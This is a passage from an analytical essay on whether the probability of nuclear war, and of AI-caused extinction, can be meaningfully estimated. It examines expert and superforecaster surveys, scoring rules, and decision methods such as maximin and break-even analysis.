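Carnegie attributes the disagreement to how poorly escalation is understood, not to the method. That is probably right about most of it, but the method must have distorted some of the totals. Some participants were new to conditional probabilities, and estimating jumps that skipped steps was optional. If the person who puts every step at 1 percent also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that an alert leads straight to an attack on an American state, that route alone has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁸. Her total, which leaves the jump out, is a hundred times smaller. Some of the very low figures may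 have come from such omissions, which would make them poor evidence of what participants believed.

Participants agreed more about which steps matter. Carnegie calculated how much the probability of all-out war would fall if the probability of a given step fell by 1 percent. On average, the last three steps up the ladder had the largest effects, and the rankings were similar at all three workshops. People can disagree widely about the probability of all-out war and still agree on the rankings, because a step's effect depends only on the share of that probability that comes from paths including the step.

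This agreement is weaker than it looks. Carnegie concedes that part of it arises because its measure tends to favour steps near the top. The rankings are also medians, and individual participants expected very different wars. Sixteen routes lead from the first rung to the last, and for every crisis the participants picked at least five different ones as the likeliest. In one crisis with North Korea, a participant was 99.999 percent sure that an all-out war would come straight from the opening incident, while another was certain that it would pass through every rung. On average, participants gave the route they picked a 70 to 75 percent chance. If five people each give 70 percent to a different route, at most one of them can be right, and most participants had themselves stressed how hard escalation is to predict.

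The answers varied less between workshops on the chance of a nuclear alert, a step several countries have taken in the past. At all three workshops, the average chance given for an alert before the hundredth death was between 40 and 45 percent.

### The risk to London

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, eight forecasters from Samotsvety estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a given Londoner within a month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million. All eight had excellent records, so a good record evidently doesn't make forecasters agree on this question.

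Peter Scoblic, a former Senate aide who worked on arms control, went through the group's combined forecast step by step and supplied his own.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, well-informed residents haven't got out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
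| Share of those present who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| **Product** | **0.0024%** | **0.035%** | **15** |

The two forecasts barely differ on whether NATO and Russia would fight a nuclear war. Nearly all of the fifteenfold gap comes from the next two steps, which both depend on whether anyone could stop a nuclear war once it had begun. Scoblic complains that 18 percent is too confident an answer to a question strategists have argued about since the start of the Cold War. He thinks even odds would be reasonable but chooses 65 percent, partly because the general in charge of American nuclear forces said in 2018 that his command's annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war.

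The Carnegie workshops don't settle this. In about two-thirds of the answers, participants rated a crisis more likely to stop after the adversary's first nuclear use than after American use, and least likely to reach an American state. That is closer to Samotsvety's view than to Scoblic's. But Carnegie counted a demonstration shot over the sea as nuclear use, and it is easier to believe that a war would stop after such a shot.

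Scoblic writes that nuclear war between the United States and Russia "approaches true Knightian uncertainty", and then, for the sake of argument, puts the risk before the invasion at 0.65 percent a year. He raised Rethink Priorities' estimate of 0.38 percent because most arms control agreements between the two countries have collapsed and both are building new weapons. These are good reasons to raise the estimate, but they don't explain why it should be 0.65 rather than 0.5 or 2. The 0.38 percent was itself an average of three very different estimates. A reader can learn from Scoblic's number that he thinks the danger has grown, and by roughly how much, but not how large it was to begin with.

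### Four months of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss their estimates, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. This suggests that their disagreement wasn't simply due to not having heard each other's reasons. The table shows the medians from the tournament and the institute's 2024 nuclear survey.

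| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2030 (asked in 2022) | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| The same by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| The same by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 (asked in 2024) | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

In 2022, the two groups differed much more about AI than about nuclear war, though the AI question concerned extinction and the nuclear one did not. The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them saying 0.25 percent or less and a quarter saying 12 percent or more. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.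 If so, people were mostly reporting what they had believed before the tournament, and the evidence they saw there was too weak to change their minds.

The superforecasters' two nuclear medians are also hard to reconcile. In 2022, they gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. At the same annual rate, the chance between 2024 and 2045 would be about 1.3 percent. Yet the superforecasters of 2024 gave only a 1 percent chance to a nuclear war in that period that killed at least 10 million people, which includes every war that kills 800 million. The samples were different, with 88 people in the first and 41 in the second, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. But because the smaller disaster came out less likely than the larger one, readers shouldn't make much of the difference between 1 and 2 percent.

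Older surveys give little reason to prefer specialists' forecasts. Williams and colleagues cite one from 1997 in which the median nuclear expert gave a 29 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and the median layperson with an interest in current affairs gave 30 percent.

For the more detailed 2024 survey, the institute emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional bodies, and 110 completed the first round. Specialists who think such probabilities are meaningless presumably did not take part. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two rounds and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

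Many of the questions concerned events that might raise the risk. The median specialist gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. These figures are at least coherent. If the overall risk is 5 percent, it is 10 percent with an invasion and about 3.3 percent without one:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 3.3% ≈ 5%

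In 2030, researchers will be able to score the 25 percent forecast but not the doubling, which is the part that bears on nuclear war.

Specialists and superforecasters agreed much more closely about how far remedies would reduce the risk than about the total risk. The survey described six measures, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median specialist thought the six together would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50 percent, and the median superforecaster said 42 percent. The Carnegie participants also agreed more about proportions than about totals. One reason may be that a measure can't cut a risk by more than 100 percent, while two people's estimates of a small risk can differ by a factor of a million. People who give similar answers of "about half" may also just be guessing.

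Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, used expert forecasts to study a single pair of countries. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 percent. It rises to 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1 percent if it doesn't. If *q* is the chance of such a deployment, the three figures imply

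3.4*q* + 1.1(1 − *q*) = 1.3, so *q* ≈ 0.09

Hu and colleagues say these deployments amplify the risk the most. The figures alone don't establish this, because the United States would be more likely to deploy such weapons if relations with China had already become much worse, and bad relations would raise the risk even without the deployments. The 2024 survey avoided this problem for the six measures by asking participants to count only each measure's causal effect.

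### What rounding costs

Carnegie would probably object to the decimal places in those figures. It warns that giving the probability of nuclear use to two or three significant figures makes escalation look better understood than it is, and suggests that forecasters might round to the nearest order of magnitude.

On ordinary political questions, the fine distinctions between forecasters' probabilities carry some information. Jeffrey Friedman, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, the forecasts became less accurate when Friedman's group rounded them into ranges that resembled verbal statements such as "unlikely".

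It is doubtful how far this extends to very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected score is worse than the best possible by

(*q* − *p*)²

Suppose a forecaster says 15 percent for two events whose true probabilities are 5 and 25 percent. Each error adds 0.01 to her expected penalty. If she says 1 percent for an event whose true probability is 0.1 percent, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds only 0.000081. An error that small barely affects her score in a tournament made up mostly of everyday questions. Friedman's result is therefore good evidence that the difference between a forecast of 20 percent and one of 30 percent carries information,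 but much weaker evidence that the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent does.

Another limit is that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues note.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the weakness of scoring rules is a reason not to trust any forecaster's record. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring the second. They conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration in practice.

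The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, since one may get easier questions than the other. But a tournament can give both the same questions. Their answers are then identical whenever the true probability is at least 1 percent, so the luck on those questions cancels out and their scores differ only on rarer events.

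The calculation for those events is short. Call the second forecaster's floor ε, which is 0.01 here, and take a question whose true probability *p* is below it. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster gains ε² − *p*² on the second if the event doesn't happen, and loses (ε − *p*)(2 − ε − *p*) if it does. Her expected gain is (ε − *p*)². Averaging over all values of *p* from 0 to ε gives

mean gain per question = ε²/3, variance ≈ ε³/3

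After *n* such questions, she is ahead with 95 percent probability if her expected total gain is 1.645 standard deviations:

*n* × ε²/3 = 1.645 × √(*n* × ε³/3), so *n* = 1.645² × 3/ε ≈ 810

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, the first forecaster gains about ε − *p* if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(ε/*p*) if it does. The mean gain and the variance are both about ε/4, so

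*n* = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, so the forecasters would have to answer about 81,000 questions in all under the Brier score and 108,000 under the logarithmic score. These figures are slightly too low because they treat the total gain as normally distributed, when only four or five of the rare events would be expected to happen. Correcting for this raises the number of rare questions to about 1,000 under the Brier score and 1,400 under the logarithmic score, but the total is still roughly 10⁵ under either. That is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score and a ten-millionth of their figure for the Brier score.

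A hundred thousand questions is still far more than any forecaster could answer carefully. But 99 in every 100 of them don't help expose the exaggerator, so organisers who wanted to catch her could ask only about rare events. They would then need about a thousand questions, which would be a big project but not an absurd one.

The exaggeration that worries Narayanan and Kapoor most, saying 1 percent when the truth is one in a million, is even easier to detect. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events of this kind should expect three to happen. If her estimates are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so seeing none would cast serious doubt on them. The number of questions needed grows as the stated probability shrinks. If she said 1 in 10,000 when the truth was one in a million, detecting the exaggeration would take about 30,000 questions, which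 is too many to be practical.

They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters toward the top of their range, since the penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite. But as they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards reporting the average. A person who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent does best by saying about 0.5 percent. That is about half the top of her range and 50 times the bottom, but she isn't exaggerating, because 0.5 percent is her degree of belief.

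### Skill that may not carry over

The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the arithmetic. They imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would be no reason to believe her, because predicting elections is too unlike predicting an alien landing.

The same goes for a test made of rare events. A tournament could ask about a thousand unlikely coups, bank failures and earthquakes. A forecaster who did well would show that she doesn't habitually inflate small probabilities, which would answer the suspicion that people say 5 percent because anything lower sounds arrogant. But her results would not show that she knows whether an AI system could escape human control, or what a frightened president would do.

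Nuclear forecasts whose periods have ended provide little evidence about whether forecasters' probabilities carry information. In the Lugar survey of 2005, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent. No attack occurred, but that outcome was only about 1.2 times as likely under a forecast of 2 percent as under one of 20 percent.

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check, because its participants answered short-term questions as well as long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The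 median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

The forecasts contained information, but not much beyond what a simple rule would have supplied. Individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule is very hard to beat on such questions, but it can still be useless as a warning. A forecast of no nuclear war in the next year has been right every year since 1945, and it scores better than a forecast of 1 percent in any year without a nuclear war.

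The institute then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried about catastrophe as the least accurate. Skill may still matter for long-term forecasts, because 38 questions are too few to separate skill cleanly from luck, and this would weaken any correlation that exists. But we can't use these results to settle the disagreement about long-term risk by siding with whoever was right about the short term.

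Because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the institute has also rewarded people for predicting what other participants will say. The idea is that careful people will converge on the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for it. In some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid policies, this has worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it may fail when there is little evidence. If participants in a future tournament started from the medians published in the last one and adjusted them slightly, their estimates would move closer together without becoming more accurate.

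The tournament's short-term questions on AI covered three tests of language models and when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. All four results have the same explanation, that AI improved faster than most people expected, so it is fairer to treat them as one result, which favours the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by perhaps three to one. Treating them as independent would raise that to about 65 to 1.

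The superforecasters gave a much lower probability of extinction than the AI specialists did, but they also underestimated AI progress the most. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice that anyone who puts stock in these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. Someone who adopted the superforecasters' 0.38 percent partly because progress looked slow should now raise their estimate.

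How much higher is unclear, because in Carlsmith's six-step argument faster progress mainly affects whether powerful systems will exist by a given date, and has much less effect on whether people would lose control of them. Specialists may also just be optimistic about how fast technology moves. On the tournament's climate questions, specialists expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

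## Whether policy can be made without probabilities

A government that can't learn the probability of nuclear war from the record or from forecasters might try to make policy without it, as Robert McNamara did in October 1962. *On the Brink*, James Blight and David Welch's 1989 history of the Cuban crisis, divides Kennedy's advisers into hawks and doves, who disagreed about whether to bomb the Soviet missiles. According to Acton, the hawks acted as if the chance of escalation were zero, and the doves as if the cost of a nuclear war were infinite. McNamara normally used what he called "probability logic", but during the crisis he used "possibility logic". He argued that nobody should order the air strikes if even one bomb might get through and destroy an American city, because whoever had ordered them would then be responsible for the worst catastrophe in the country's history.

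The argument is equally strong whether the chance of escalation is 1 percent or 30 percent. But it only counts against air strikes if the alternatives couldn't also lead to nuclear war, and a blockade could.

In the Brookings commentary, Nelson and Montgomery recommend possibilistic reasoning for the war in Ukraine, in which governments accept that Putin might use a nuclear weapon, work out how that could happen, and close off those paths. An all-out war would bring him no reward, so they concentrate on limited uses that he might think would help him. Because modern armies are too dispersed for a small nuclear weapon to be much use on the battlefield, Nelson and Montgomery expect that he would use one mainly to show resolve and protect his rule. They recommend that NATO assure him that it isn't trying to overthrow him, and hint that this could change if he used a nuclear weapon.

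This is sensible advice, but it already includes a judgement about which kind of nuclear use is more likely. The hint is also risky, because if Putin used a weapon anyway, he would then think his survival was at stake and might be more willing to use another. Whether the hint is worth making depends on how likely it is to prevent the first use and how likely it is to provoke a second. Nelson and Montgomery presumably think it is worth making, though they give no number.

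### Making war impossible

In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, first published in 1985, the political theorist Robert Goodin tries to avoid even judgements of this kind. He shares the sceptics' doubts about putting a probability on nuclear war, and adds that nobody can say with confidence whether a new weapon, such as a cruise missile or a space-based defence, makes war more or less likely. Yet the most anyone can claim for deterrence is that it will probably prevent war, so relying on it means "playing the odds without knowing the odds", which he considers reckless with millions of lives at stake.

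Goodin sorts outcomes into the impossible, the possible and the certain, and judges a policy by whether it moves a disaster from one category to another. He thinks this is the right method when people can't reliably say how a policy changes the probability of a disaster but can reliably say what it rules out. He thought this was true of nuclear policy. If one of the two superpowers gave up its nuclear weapons and kept only conventional forces designed for defence, he argues, the other would have no reason to launch a full-scale nuclear attack, because the attack would destroy what it wanted to conquer. All-out nuclear war would then be impossible, whereas deterrence leaves it possible.

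The argument assumes that only two countries have very large arsenals. Goodin says that with three, all but one would have to disarm. China has been enlarging its arsenal, so the assumption is less secure now than it was in 1985.

Goodin also assumes that neither superpower has a mad or genocidal government. At a conference where he presented the argument, the strategist Colin Gray objected that people are not very good at predicting such leaders far in advance, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its defences. Goodin replied that no leader could start a holocaust on his first day in office. He was "inclined to assume" that others would see a dangerous leader coming and could rearm in time.

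That assumption is a judgement of probability. Goodin calls an outcome impossible if no credible scenario leads to it, which is also a judgement of probability. He admits in a note that credibility comes in degrees, which could be turned into ordinary probabilities. If so, disarmament would make an all-out attack very unlikely rather than impossible, and the case for disarmament depends on how unlikely such an attack is under deterrence.

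Another participant, Doug Lackey, said that on Goodin's logic people should remove every potentially lethal object from their homes. Goodin answered that people have enough experience with kitchen knives to estimate reasonably well how often they are used for murder, but have no such experience with nuclear weapons. So he doesn't object to living with a possible disaster when the odds are known to be low. His argument works only if the odds of nuclear war are unknown and the effect of disarming is almost certain, and the second condition is hard to establish without the kind of evidence he says is missing.

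### Comparisons without numbers

Five years before Goodin, the philosopher Gregory Kavka had also doubted that anyone could calculate the expected harm from deterrence, but reached the opposite conclusion. He described a superpower as choosing between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Under the maximin rule, a government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it should disarm however unlikely nuclear war is. Kavka found that implausible. He proposed a disaster avoidance principle for such cases, under which a government that can rank the risks but not measure them should choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Since he thought domination after disarming was more likely than war under deterrence, he concluded that deterrence was permissible.

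McMahan (1986) sets out an argument for American disarmament that also compares probabilities without measuring them. It holds that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, as long as the increase isn't significantly greater than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. Some invented figures show how this principle can conflict with Kavka's:

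| Policy | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of domination | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 10% | 11% |

Kavka's principle favours deterrence, because its total risk of disaster is 10 percent and disarmament's is 11 percent. McMahan's principle favours disarmament, because it lowers the chance of war by four percentage points and raises the chance of domination by five, which is only slightly more. Kavka counts the two disasters equally, which is hard to accept if one kills hundreds of millions of people and the other doesn't. But McMahan's principle requires more information, because a government has to know how the two changes compare in size as well as which option is riskier overall.

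Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that the rational response to a risk may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood, or neither. Kavka and McMahan both assume that comparisons are available. If Goodin is right that nobody can tell whether a new policy raises or lowers the risk, neither of their principles is any use. Making policy "without probabilities" can therefore mean having only comparisons or not having even those, and a government that makes comparisons is already relying on probabilities in a weak form.

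### When every option could end in nuclear war

Knightian uncertainty is often taken as a reason for maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes eliminating the worst case as a tempting response with serious problems. The war in Ukraine illustrates one of them. Acton thinks that withdrawing Western support would almost eliminate the risk of Russia using a nuclear weapon to keep Crimea. But an emboldened Putin might then attack a NATO country, and nuclear use in that war would be more likely to end in Armageddon. Continuing support and withdrawing it have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

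The same thing happened over Cuba. McNamara argued from the possibility of losing a city, while Goodin notes that Kennedy said he had to accept some nuclear danger now "to avoid certain war later". Both men argued from possibilities and certainties, McNamara for caution and Kennedy for confrontation.

Goodin tries to avoid this problem by also counting how many paths to disaster a policy leaves open. But such a count has the same weakness as the count of fourteen scenarios, because it depends on how finely someone divides the paths.

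The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions. Defenders of the principle replied that it is meant for cases of deep uncertainty, which his proofs didn't cover. Stewart's *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends the proofs to those cases, so this defence fails for the versions Peterson criticised. The result doesn't rule out every kind of caution, and Stewart discusses an alternative way to express it.

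Ben-Haim offers a method for choosing between deterrence options "without any probabilistic assumptions". A planner sets a requirement that the policy has to meet and asks how wrong her estimates could be before it fails. A policy that looks better by her estimates may fail if they are slightly wrong, while one that looks worse may still meet the requirement if they are badly wrong. This can be a good reason to prefer the second policy. But withstanding large errors matters little if those errors are barely credible, so the planner still needs some view of which errors are likely.

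### Acton's change of mind

In March 2022, Acton regarded nuclear use as a case of Knightian uncertainty. He compared forecasting it to forecasting a modern American presidential election using only the results from before 1804, when the country changed its electoral system. He recommended looking for policies that would make nuclear use less likely, without trying to estimate by how much.

A year later, he still thought such forecasts were very difficult, but he had decided he had been wrong about their value. Fear of escalation was shaping American policy on Ukraine, so officials were already assuming something about how likely escalation was. He argued that they would do better to state that assumption so others could test it.

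His main example is a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. If the chance that Russia would respond with a nuclear weapon is 0.01 percent, it is rational to give Ukraine the equipment it needs, unless one is almost sure that any nuclear use would lead to all-out war. If the chance is 10 percent, it is equally rational to hesitate. An official who knows only that the aid would increase the risk can't tell which situation she is in.

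This seems right, and it shows when comparing risks is not enough. A government choosing an alert level needs only the ratio between the risks of mistaken and deliberate war, because it is trading one risk of nuclear war for another. A government deciding what to do about Crimea is also trading a risk of nuclear war against the recovery of Ukrainian territory, so it has to know how much risk it is accepting.

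Acton's change of mind doesn't extend to long-run estimates like Hellman's. He doubts the value of estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over the next fifty years, because the most likely path is so hard to identify in advance. Before the invasion, he thought the main danger was direct NATO intervention, but a year into the war he thought that if it turned nuclear, the cause would very probably be Crimea. He wants forecasts about specific scenarios, with their uncertainty stated honestly, that are short enough for busy officials to debate. He strongly doubts that Putin himself knows what he would do if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

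These forecasts are still difficult, and experts at Acton's own workshops later disagreed enormously about escalation. Some officials might easily say 0.01 percent and others 10 percent. Stating the numbers wouldn't settle the argument, but the officials would learn that they disagree about Russia and not about how much Crimea matters, and they could ask the intelligence agencies for evidence about Russia.

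### The numbers behind policy on Ukraine

American officials did have at least one probability estimate. An intelligence assessment from the autumn of 2022 gave a 50 percent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, whose account the Carnegie Endowment cites. President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon" after the briefing, and the United States began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences.

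The 50 percent forecast applied only if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops, so it was not the overall chance of nuclear war. If officials had thought an encirclement was 20 percent likely, for example, the chance of nuclear use by that route would have been 10 percent. Russia withdrew the troops across the Dnipro river in November 2022, so the condition was never met and nobody can score the forecast.

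It's also unclear how much depended on the number. Warning Moscow had few downsides compared with the harm a nuclear strike would do, and would have been worthwhile at 5 percent too. The estimate mattered more for decisions where either choice had serious downsides, such as whether to send long-range weapons. Antony Blinken, then Biden's secretary of state, acknowledged in early 2025 that fear of nuclear use was part of why the United States was reluctant to supply them. He said that "even if the possibility went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing was more serious when it came to nuclear weapons.

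Blinken's remark combines both kinds of logic. An increase from 5 to 15 percent is a strong reason for caution, because it means one additional nuclear attack in every ten such situations. But if nothing is ever more serious than nuclear weapons, an increase from 0.05 to 0.15 percent would count just as much, so the figures would make no difference. The United States sent Ukraine many weapons that carried some risk of escalation, so officials must have thought that some increases in the risk were small enough to accept.

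### Which side of the line

A government often doesn't need to know a probability precisely. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and would cut the annual probability of nuclear war, *p*, by a tenth. Suppose also that a war would cost $100 trillion, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. The measure is worth its cost if

0.1 × *p* × $100 trillion > $10 billion, or *p* > 0.1%

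This is called break-even analysis. It replaces the question of what the probability is with the easier question of whether it is above or below 0.1 percent. The line moves with the cost of the measure:

| Annual cost | Worth paying if the annual probability is above |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.001% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 1% |

Break-even analysis works well with imprecise probability, which uses a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone who accepts Hellman's range of 0.3 to 3 percent can approve the $10 billion measure without choosing a figure within the range, and someone whose range is 0.001 to 0.05 percent can reject it. More precision would help only someone whose range includes the break-even probability.

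Suppose her range is 0.01 to 1 percent, which makes the measure worth between $1 billion and $100 billion a year. If she gives the two ends equal credence, its average value is $50.5 billion, and she should approve it. But a supporter of imprecise probabilities may say that she has no reason to weight them equally. In that case she needs another rule, and she can't use evidence about nuclear war to choose one. She would approve the measure if she cautiously used the highest probability in the range, but reject it if she changed policy only when every probability in the range supported the change.

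If she does weight the ends equally, she can also work out what better information is worth. Without it, she pays for the measure whichever end is right, and half the time she spends $10 billion to gain $1 billion. Learning the true probability would save her $9 billion in those cases, or $4.5 billion a year on average, which would justify a lot of research if research could find that probability.

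Uncertainty about the other inputs is a bigger problem for the calculation. Goodin's doubt about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk applies to the assumption that the measure cuts it by a tenth. If there is a 60 percent chance that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by a tenth, the expected cut is only 2 percent, and the probability of war above which the measure is worth buying rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If both are equally likely, the measure isn't worth buying at any probability of war. For many decisions, then, knowing how a measure changes the risk is more important than knowing the total risk.

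The size of the loss also matters. If a nuclear war is infinitely bad, as the doves of 1962 seemed to assume, the probability needed to justify action falls to zero, and any measure that might help is justified whatever its drawbacks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a similar argument that even a tiny chance of extinction from AI should be everyone's top priority, because the loss of all future lives would be unfathomably bad. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the possible reward is infinite. They add that the problem remains even if the loss is finite, since a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would still seem to justify drastic measures.

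Whether the disagreement over probabilities matters for policy depends on what the measures cost. Suppose, for illustration, that we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, so that human extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Restrictions on AI that cost $1 trillion a year and halved the risk would be worthwhile if that risk were above 0.025 percent a year. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, or about 0.04 and 0.005 percent a year if spread evenly. The restrictions would therefore be worthwhile on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

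A monitoring programme that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk by only a hundredth would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.00125 percent a year, and both groups should support it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates. But it also means that a government can avoid relying on the estimates only when the policies are cheap. To decide whether to restrict AI development, it would need to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor trust the estimates least for that decision.

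### Who has to justify what

Pelopidas and Egeland doubt that anyone can measure the risk of nuclear war, and Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about AI catastrophe. On OUPblog, Pelopidas and Egeland conclude that people who want disarmament should appeal to moral commitments or an ethic of restraint, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. Uncertainty alone can't support both conclusions, so each pair must also be assuming something about who has to justify themselves when the risk is unknown.

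Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a note, calling the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates. Those people therefore have to defend the estimates, including against the suspicion that they are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and treat them as outside the essay's scope. They say they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

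Pelopidas and Egeland don't say who bears the burden of proof, but their complaint that nobody can hold nuclear-armed leaders accountable suggests they would place it on the people who keep the weapons. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's position if governments have no right to nuclear weapons comparable to a person's freedom to write software, which seems reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to legitimacy to protect people from the state, so their argument doesn't extend to the state's own arsenal.

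However, the law doesn't always favor private activity when its risks are uncertain. As Goodin points out, tort law makes anyone who engages in an "ultrahazardous" activity liable for the harm it causes, whether or not the harm was probable. Drug companies also have to show that a new drug is safe enough before they sell it. The burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict AI development if it is like developing ordinary software, but on the developers if it is more like handling explosives. Choosing between these comparisons already requires a rough view of how dangerous AI is.

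Aryeh Englander, the reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restrictions would increase the risk, wrote that if the forecasts are as unreliable as the essay claims, it isn't clear whether governments should restrict AI development or leave it alone. Another reader agreed but added that restrictions might have enormous costs, which people who worry about AI seemed not to count.

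Narayanan and Kapoor had imagined a forecast, without evidence, that aliens would land within ten years. A third reader changed the example so that a ship had already landed. There would still be no past cases for calculating the chance of disaster, but people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it understood them better. Neither example has a reference class, but only the second gives a government reason to act. So a lack of statistics can't by itself show that a precaution is unjustified. The disagreement is about whether today's AI systems are more like the ship or the forecast.

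In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that long-run probabilities can inform policy, alongside tools such as scenario planning. One reason she gives is that forecasters can be held accountable, because people can check who has been consistently accurate about AI progress. People can check forecasts of milestones this way but not forecasts of extinction, so a government that relied on an extinction forecast would have to defend the reasoning behind it.

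### Words in place of numbers

Governments and companies that prefer not to give a numerical probability often use words instead. NATO defines "highly unlikely" as a probability between 0 and 10 percent. Both of Acton's figures for Crimea, 0.01 percent and 10 percent, fit that definition, although he thinks they support opposite policies. An intelligence officer could therefore use the term correctly without giving the president the information needed to choose between those policies.

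Scoblic and Mandel took 5 percent, the middle of NATO's range for "highly unlikely", as the chance that NATO and Russian troops would fight in 2022. They combined it with a 95 percent chance that Russia would then use nuclear weapons and a 50 percent chance that the war would spread to strategic targets, which gave about a 2.4 percent chance of a nuclear strike on NATO cities. Starting from 1 percent would have given about 0.5 percent, and starting from 10 percent about 4.8 percent, though both starting points are also "highly unlikely". Scoblic and Mandel also warn that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero, so a reassuring estimate can turn unwarranted anxiety into unwarranted apathy. A phrase like "highly unlikely" probably makes it easier to round down.

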